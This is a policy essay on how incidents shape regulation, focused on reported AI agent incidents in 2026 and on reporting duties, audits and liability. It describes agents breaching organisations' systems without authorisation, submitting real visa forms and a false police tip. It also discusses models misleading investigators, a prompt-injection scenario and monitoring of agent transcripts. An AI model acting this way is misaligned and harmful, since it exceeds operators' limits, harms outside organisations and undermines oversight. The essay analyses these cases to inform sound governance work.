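In 2018 Coffee thought Europe was better protected against later weakening of its rules, because no single party or election controls the European Union. That protection looks less secure now that the European Commission has proposed giving organizations more time to report data breaches and requiring them to report fewer.

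### Deaths, money and the choice of examiner

How quickly a failure leads to new rules seems to depend more on how many people feel affected, and whether they know about one another, than on whether people died, were injured or lost money. Many people had money in the stock market when Enron collapsed, and a new law followed in under eight months. The Therac-25 accidents harmed only six patients, at four clinics, and hospitals had no reporting duty until more than five years later.

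The type of harm affects what kind of rule follows. After explosions, governments tested equipment and licensed its operators. Accounting frauds led to new audit procedures and signed certificates, and bank losses led to capital requirements. In each field, officials built on methods that professionals already used.

A failure is easier to dismiss as one firm's fault when no other firm has failed in a similar way. People could dismiss Enron as an isolated case until WorldCom disclosed its own fraud. No similar case soon followed the failures at Knight and CrowdStrike. McKesson & Robbins is the main exception, because that single fraud changed audits across the country. Its auditors had followed normal practice, so every other audit firm could see that it might have missed a similar fraud.

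The government took over steamboat inspection but left company audits to private auditors. Steamboat passengers could not choose or supervise an inspector, whereas shareholders at least have a board that is supposed to act for them. Auditors were also already an organised profession with something to lose, and they changed their own procedures in 1939, before the SEC had finished its report.

Insurers did much of the inspecting of factory boilers. That works when losses are frequent enough to price and the insurer has to pay for most of the harm. Neither condition held for a hidden fraud large enough to destroy a bank, and supervisors made banks hold capital instead.

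### Who should examine AI companies?

Several recent studies apply histories like these to AI. The most systematic, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), compares nine audit regimes. Eight are in the United States and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products and three kinds of cybersecurity. The ninth covers large online platforms in the European Union.

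Researchers divided each audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They recorded whether public or private bodies carried out each stage, then scored each industry on the harm it could do to outsiders, how uncertain its risks were, how much it cost to check a company's claims and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies did more of the work where these scores were high. In aviation, public bodies take part in every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

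Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from this. A government first asks how critical an audit is on those four measures. It then considers who has the staff, skill and access to do the work efficiently, and finally picks a type of auditor to match. For AI, public bodies would take part directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings or to dangerous information. Private firms could do most audits of management and security under public supervision, along with tests that need only ordinary access to a model. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

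The study shows who audits these industries but doesn't measure how well they do it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that a regime works if its auditors suit the industry's risks. Their scores are also rough, because they use salary levels to measure how specialised the skills are, and the length and state of international standards to measure how uncertain the risks are. Company accounts score relatively low for potential harm, which may be too low given how much Enron's investors lost.

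The boiler cases suggest two additions to Stein and colleagues' account. The first is who pays the inspectors. Those of 1838 were publicly appointed but had little independence because boiler owners still paid them. Stein and colleagues already warn that publicly appointed auditors can have conflicts of interest. The second is a separate role for insurers, which their account lacks. If insurers could price the harm from AI systems, they might examine those systems more carefully than an ordinary private auditor would.

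### What other studies take from past failures

Chatham House, a British policy institute, examined the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic to see when a crisis might lead to international rules on AI. It identifies four conditions:

- People have to see the event as a shared crisis.
- Someone must have accepted authority to act.
- Institutions that can carry out decisions need to exist already.
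- The main parties' interests have to align well enough for the reform to last.

WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but there was little international change, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. The CrowdStrike outage supports this explanation, since no regulator was responsible for software updates. It fits less well with Chatham House's suggestion that narrow technical crises in established sectors are good candidates for rapid coordination. Engineers coordinated the repair quickly, but this didn't lead to new rules.

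Chatham House also concludes that crises speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. The cases in the table broadly fit this conclusion, because five of the sixteen failures led first to an extension of older oversight, and the Tempe crash did so in the United States.

The way other studies choose their cases limits what they can show. Lupo argues from aviation and road safety that regulators get the knowledge they need from incidents, so governments should collect data on AI incidents. His argument for collecting data is good, but both industries have a long history of regulation, and he doesn't compare them with industries where incidents changed nothing. The three public databases he examined held 430 cases, 871 cases and 2,052 reports. All relied on media coverage, so they will miss many incidents that nobody reported, much as counts of data breaches did before companies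 had to notify anyone.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorts eleven past failures into three types. In institutional failures, executives never built a culture of compliance. In procedural failures, training and procedures didn't match the company's policy. In performance failures, a person or machine failed to do its job. Knight would fit at least two of these types, so they work better as a checklist than as a classification. The sample also leaves out similar companies that avoided disaster, so we can't tell how many had the same weaknesses but were lucky.

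*Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) avoids some of this problem by starting with technologies (commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet) rather than disasters. It examines whether existing powers could deal with some of AI's risks before governments build a new framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) covers how Britain regulates medicines, food, finance, transport and energy. Those regulators also pursue fair treatment, competition and public trust, so a history of disasters alone gives a narrow picture of what regulation is for.

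## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the duty to report them

The databases of AI incidents that Lupo examined in 2023 all relied on news coverage. In July 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing accounts of their own agents entering other organisations' computers without permission. Some of these events had gone unnoticed for months, even by the companies. Most happened during tests of a model, and it is doubtful that any law required any of them to be reported.

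### What the agents affected and who heard about it

OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident. On 21 July it announced that several of its models had left a closed test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The agents had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

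Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, which record what a model did step by step. It reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, wider search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. The company says it has notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

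In June an OpenAI agent breached a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI had known for a month and sent the news to a general public inbox. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

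Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases, several of them on government websites. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's site, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that it did this once in May and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them.

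In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and it filled in the form as somebody who might know about a case. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

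| Incident | What it affected | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When those affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | The company's infrastructure | By July 2026 | By 21 July | By 21 July |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare | A government statistics site | June | About August | September |
| Claude, cybersecurity tests | Systems of four organisations | One in January, three by July | Three by 30 July, one in August | By 9 September |
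| Claude, visa forms | The State Department's live site | May and August | By early October | Early October |
| Claude, police tip | A police website | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |

These are only the best-known cases. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI disclosed six reports of worrying behaviour in September. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

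Anthropic says its October cases had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair judging by the results. The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". If a false tip had got past the spam filter, a detective could have spent days on it.

The police also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The full delay was 81 days, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for more than two months. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved a week or two in Philadelphia and about four weeks in Australia, where OpenAI knew but waited to give notice. The visa forms are the best argument for faster detection, because the company could have prevented the other 19 applications if somebody had noticed the first one in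 May.

### Which existing duties applied

No American federal law is aimed at incidents of this kind. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews the general laws that might apply. Listed companies must disclose cyber incidents that are material to investors, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed that summer. State breach laws apply when personal information is exposed, but most of the reported attacks exposed none. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that misrepresent how safe their products are, which gives companies a reason to be accurate about incidents they mention but no duty to mention them. A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it does harm.

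California does have a law written for AI developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

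- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The Act sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single event.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

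The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, and California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Only the fourth kind of incident can be reported before anyone is hurt, and it requires evidence of both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer whose agent has broken into one company's servers can reasonably say it has evidence of neither.

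New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta find no agent incident so far that clearly meets that definition, so the two laws will mostly speed up reporting of a kind of incident that has not yet happened.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The EU's voluntary code of practice of 2025 sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious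 harm to property or the environment.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all, because it doesn't fit any of the Act's listed harms well. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance on that point isn't binding.

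| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force |

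In a hypothetical case from early 2027, an agent under test enters a hospital's booking system and cancels 200 appointments. The developer, which is covered by all three state laws, discovers this on 10 February. If the hospital rebooks everybody in time and nobody is harmed, the developer would probably not have to report the incident to any of the three states. It might have to report it to the AI Office if the hospital were in Europe and the disruption were serious enough.

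If a patient dies after missing treatment, the developer has lost control of a model and someone has died as a result. The developer's reports are due in New York and Illinois by 13 February and in California by 25 February, counting from discovery. If other patients are still in danger, California requires it to warn an authority by 11 February. The agent did the same thing in both versions, which differ only in whether the hospital caught up with its bookings.

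A reporting duty triggered by harm is easy to apply, because everyone can tell whether a person has died, and it spares officials thousands of reports about trivial events. But it leaves most of the evidence about what agents are likely to do next unreported.

The laws also cover companies based on the size of their models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law sets its scope by the money and computation used in training, which are poor guides to what an agent can do once connected to a company's accounts. They would look at how independently an agent acts, where it is used and which tools it has. The Philadelphia tip supports their objection, since Haiku models are Anthropic's small and cheap ones. Matias and Zhang also note that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what happens to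 it afterwards. They would therefore spread reporting duties along the whole supply chain.

### The federal definition of a control incident

In mid-October the American agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a definition that doesn't depend on harm. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), lists ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's official term for AI since an executive order of 29 September.

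All ten practices are voluntary. NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt them, and a company that ignores them breaks no law.

An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

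A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If Anthropic's network had blocked the model from reaching the State Department's site, the attempt would probably have been a near miss.

The guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's infrastructure was the target. An event can also be a control incident alone, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a robot arm when it shouldn't.

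The visa forms fit the definition well. The operator had limited the task to a practice copy, nobody told the model to use the live site, and 20 applications to a government seem significant. It is less clear whether they were also a cybersecurity incident. The State Department said its systems were never compromised. But NIST's definition also includes violations of acceptable use policies, and a false application may well violate the site's terms.

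Suppose a criminal hijacks a travel company's agent, which reads customers' emails and changes their bookings. He sends an email containing hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent sends him the passenger list. This is a cybersecurity incident because the passenger list was the target. It is not primarily a control incident, because the guidance treats an action directed by an attacker as instructed. If the agent then deleted its own log without being told to, that second action could still count as a control incident.

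The same travel company might also run a script, a short fixed program, that deletes expired bookings every night. If a programmer mistypes a date and the script deletes 3,000 current bookings, that isn't a control incident, because a script doesn't choose its actions. It probably isn't a cybersecurity incident either, because the script had permission to delete bookings. The classification would change if an AI agent had written the script and run it on live bookings after being told to use a test copy. How to classify the deletion of PocketOS's database in April similarly depends on whether the agent broke a limit that its operator had set, even an unspoken one.

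People will disagree about which limits an operator has set without stating them. Anthropic told Haiku to carry out tasks on random web pages, which could include filling in a form. The tip counts as a control incident only because any sensible operator would rule out lying to the police. Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases raise a different problem. The models were told to attack targets in what was described as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to real systems. The operator had asked for an attack, but not on the organisations that owned those systems, and the guidance doesn't say how closely an action has to match an instruction.

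The word "significant" is also undefined. The guidance leaves a common severity scale to future work and calls for each company to set its own criteria for now, so two companies could classify identical events differently. The NSA's announcement describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance requires no outside impact and measures the agent's actions against the operator's limits. A company that read only the announcement might therefore omit every incident that stayed inside its own network, where early warnings are most likely to appear.

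### Evidence and reports under the guidance

Under the guidance, companies should collect and keep evidence. According to Hoefer's summary, this means keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstructing what the agent did, finding the root cause and writing a report afterwards. A company should also strengthen its controls before it lets the agent resume work.

Anthropic's searches show both the value of such records and their limits. The January incident came to light only because the transcripts still existed in August, but nobody had noticed it in the seven months between. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic first filtered them for signs of internet access and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained, about 2 per cent. This is probably the only practical way to search so many records, but it means that a Claude model decided whether other Claude models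 had misbehaved. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to reduce the problem. It would be useful to have a different company's model, or people reading a random sample, check the results as well.

The guidance recommends three reporting practices for companies, which are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It sets up channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. It also recommends that companies create their own channels so that affected outsiders can reach them. Governments may need similar channels, since OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a general inbox.

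After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for these disclosures. No statute backs this demand, so it only expresses what the administration expects. Companies may still comply to stay on good terms with the government, and may follow the accord several of them signed at the White House in September for the same reason.

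NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May, two months before OpenAI's announcement, at which more than 400 people discussed how to handle failures of AI systems as well as attacks on them. NIST traces the workshop to a federal plan of July 2025, so the incidents did not start this work. They probably do explain why the guidance concentrates on training and testing, where most of them happened. Much of the rest of the guidance builds on NIST's older cybersecurity advice, which it refers to throughout.

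Measured against the five tests for a distinct governance category, the American guidance supplies a definition and describes the records to keep, but it places no legal duty on anyone, requires no examiner to look into reports, and carries no consequence. The European rules for serious incidents come closer to meeting the tests. They have a definition, though its scope is disputed, as well as a named duty-holder, a duty to document, an office that investigates, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But they were written for harm done by powerful models in general, so they may not cover an agent that exceeds its limits without hurting anyone.

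### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief makes seven proposals for state and European law:

1. Require reports of near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
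6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The events of 2026 support the second proposal most strongly. The breach of Hugging Face and all of the Claude incidents described here came from testing, so a rule limited to products on sale would not cover them.

The third addresses a gap in European law, which doesn't require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI agreed, and GovAI complains that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions open. By contrast, an aircraft operator can't refuse an accident investigation or decide what it covers.

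Better attribution would have helped in Philadelphia, where the police had a tip in their records that seemed to come from a member of the public. They learned its source only because Anthropic told them. A label on an agent's traffic might have let the police site reject the form, but this wouldn't work if the agent dropped the label or its operator never added one.

Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. Near misses could also show which safeguards catch the problem and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. But they are harder to cover with a reporting duty because there are so many of them. An agent that tries a blocked address and gives up has arguably come close to an incident, and a large developer may see this thousands of times a day. NHTSA left near misses out of its crash-reporting order for a similar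 reason. A workable rule would probably require individual reports only for the most serious near misses and yearly counts for the rest, along with the number of tasks the agents had carried out.

Reports also need a common format before anyone can add them up. Matias and Zhang note that no standards yet exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. Without standards, a rise in the total might mean only that one company had started counting differently. NIST plans to work on evidence collection, information sharing, and how to divide responsibility among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

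### Candid reports and lawsuits

A good incident report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same document. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible, or to wait until an internal investigation ends, as OpenAI did over Medicare. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

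GovAI proposes a safe harbour, a legal promise to spare a company a particular penalty if it reports early and honestly. CIRCIA already gives critical infrastructure companies similar protection for their cyber incident reports. An AI version could keep the report out of court but leave the logs available to anyone with a claim, so the company could still be held liable for the damage. The company could lose the protection if its report was late or false.

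No one knows how far such protection should go, which is a good reason for GovAI to propose pilots. Lawyers will keep advising developers not to report incidents if the protection is too narrow, but if it is too broad, a developer could report an incident mainly to shield itself from claims by the people it harmed. Other developers may also conclude from the European investigation of OpenAI that notifying the AI Office brings trouble they could have avoided. But if the office never questioned reports that lacked detail, developers would soon submit only reports of that kind.

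### What the people affected are owed

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This is partly unfair, because the guidance asks companies to coordinate with affected parties. But it is written mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and because it is voluntary, it gives a business no right to be told that someone else's agent has been in its systems.

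The binding rules do little to ensure that affected organisations are told. California's 15-day reports and Europe's serious incident reports go to officials. Breach notification laws help people whose personal data an intruder has taken, but not a company whose server an agent has merely entered or altered. That company must rely on the developer to tell it voluntarily, or detect the intrusion on its own.

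A duty to warn could be quite modest. Within a few days of discovering an incident, the developer would tell the affected organisation when the agent was active, which accounts or pages it used and what it appears to have changed. The organisation could then check its own systems while the developer kept investigating why the agent acted as it did. OpenAI's preliminary findings would have been enough for Australian officials to start checking their systems in August.

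## Should AI agents have their own audits and liability rules?

A duty to warn means an organisation learns when somebody else's agent has been in its systems, but it doesn't require anyone to test agents beforehand, and it doesn't determine who pays for the damage. In the autumn of 2026 the American government sought outside testing through a voluntary agreement with six companies, while Australia announced plans for a law and a regulator.

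### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which has four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
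2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone who runs or checks the controls, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking evidently responds to the summer's incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links it to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Banks have long used the layered structure, dividing risk control among the staff who run a business, the staff who monitor it and the internal auditors, with a board committee above them.

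Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirement. It leaves room for later "laws or regulations" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", and David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its Super Intelligence Force. The list of companies now names SpaceX in place of xAI. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has promised that by 31 December it will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee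 meeting on compliance. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would check, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley has and the accord lacks

The accord closely resembles the system Congress created for company accounts after Enron, in which managers, outside auditors and independent directors all help check internal controls.

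| | Sarbanes-Oxley | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the controls | A recognised published framework | Each company's own standards |
| Who may audit | Firms registered with the oversight board | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator |
| Who hires the auditor | The board's audit committee | Not specified |
| Published result | Yes, in the annual report | Not specified |
| Enforcer | The SEC and the oversight board | None |
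| Penalties | Fines, bans, and prison for false certificates | None |

The missing criteria matter because the auditor assesses only whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 tests of an agent in a year and requires staff to read one transcript in every thousand. If staff read those 200 transcripts, the auditor would find that the control works as intended, even though nobody read the other 199,800. An auditor of financial controls would also have to judge whether the policy could catch a serious error.

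*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The complaint is a good one, although Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and benefits if companies need accredited auditors. Two developers could keep the same promise with examinations of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, which Sarbanes-Oxley prohibits for financial controls.

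The Federal Trade Commission is the nearest thing to an enforcer. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he knows what the companies promised. If a signatory advertised an independent audit that never happened, the commission might have a case against it for misleading the public. But a promise of "robust" controls is probably too vague to enforce this way.

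A government examiner would avoid some of these conflicts but might create others. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about the centre's independence. The SEC's control of the accounting oversight board raises a similar doubt, but that control is public and based in law.

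### The federal bills and the licensing of evaluators

Outside checks on AI developers were under discussion in Congress before the best-known incidents became public. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It is dated 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI announced that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

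On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to change that wording. None of these proposals is law.

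The argument for licensing evaluators is that developers choose and pay them, so a developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can hire a more agreeable one. A licensed evaluator, like an accountant, would risk losing its licence if it approved a bad control. Anthropic would be among the companies examined, so it has an interest in how strict the rules for evaluators are.

There are good reasons to hesitate about licensing evaluators, though. Few people can test advanced models well, and many of them work for small research groups that might struggle to meet licensing rules designed for large audit firms. Regulators would also have to decide what a competent evaluator should know before evaluators have agreed on their methods.

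Registration might be enough at first. Evaluators would give their names, funding and methods to a public body, which would inspect their work and could ban them for doing it badly. The accounting oversight board works much like this, although individual accountants also need state licences. Registration wouldn't keep out incompetent newcomers, but it would make them less likely to do a second bad audit.

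### Australia's review and its planned regulator

In September the Australian government ordered a rapid review of the breach of its Medicare statistics site. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticises the government, because its procedures for cyber incidents assumed a malicious attacker and officials were slow to see that an agent acting without one raised wider policy questions.

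The review makes 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all on 10 November, but several only ask officials to consider or explore a measure. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to explore legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how officials can use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no new duty.

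Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further the same day. He announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and said that developers would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would also have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
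- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- keep up with changes in standards and rules

These duties would fall on developers of the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A business that connects a small, cheap model to its customers' accounts may therefore not have to meet them.

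| Australian measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Six duties, including incident reporting | Announced; bill planned for 2027 |
| AI safety regulator with penalties | Announced; bill planned for 2027 |
| Protection for companies that report promptly | Officials are exploring options |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Officials are considering options |

The most unusual idea, the failure-to-prevent offence, would apply to a company whose AI model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to rule out the excuse that someone didn't know the computer was dangerous.

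Australia has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024 a company has been guilty if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Lawmakers writing a version for AI would have to decide whether prosecutors must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable steps, or the developer must prove that it took them. Prosecutors would need the developer's own test records to prove their case, and putting the burden on the developer would give it a good reason to keep those records.

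OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company would have broken the planned law, he didn't answer directly. A reasonable test for the bill, when it arrives, is whether it covers the breach that inspired it. If it doesn't, the government would need to explain why.

If Parliament passes what Albanese described, Australia will have a named duty-holder, an examiner and a consequence for non-compliance, all of which the White House accord lacks. The bill has not been published, so it is unclear whether it will also include a usable definition and a duty to keep records.

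### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, argued that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses did. Many court cases involve people who sell horses, race them, treat their illnesses or get kicked by them. A course that collected these cases would teach very little, because the sale of a horse is mainly a matter of contract and a kick is mainly a matter of negligence. He thought lawyers should learn the general rules and apply them. He also warned that legislators who write special rules for a fast-changing technology will probably get them wrong.

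Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He argued that law is only one of four things that regulate behaviour, along with social norms, markets and what he called architecture, meaning how the physical world or a piece of software is built. A law against selling pornography to children works in a shop partly because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is ten years old. A website's operator can't see this, so the same law fails online unless someone changes the software, and legislators have to decide whether to require that change.

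Lessig's reply suggests deciding whether a technology needs its own law by checking whether it changes a fact that an existing rule depends on. If the fact still holds, the old rule will probably do. Orders on a stock exchange reach the market under a broker's identifier whether a person or a program sends them, so regulators could extend the rules for brokers. Traffic law depends on there being a driver, and a self-driving car doesn't have one, so Britain created new legal roles.

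Easterbrook's warning about legislators also holds up fairly well. The European Commission proposed special liability rules for AI in 2022, before agents were in common use, and withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The case for treating AI agents as a separate category rests on four claims. Each is that agents remove something existing rules depend on.

### Agents act without instruction

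Most rules about tools assume that a tool does what its user makes it do. An agent can choose a step nobody asked for, as Claude did when it filled in a real visa form instead of a practice copy.

The law already holds employers liable for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employees disobeyed instructions. Courts have also been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the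 harm autonomously.

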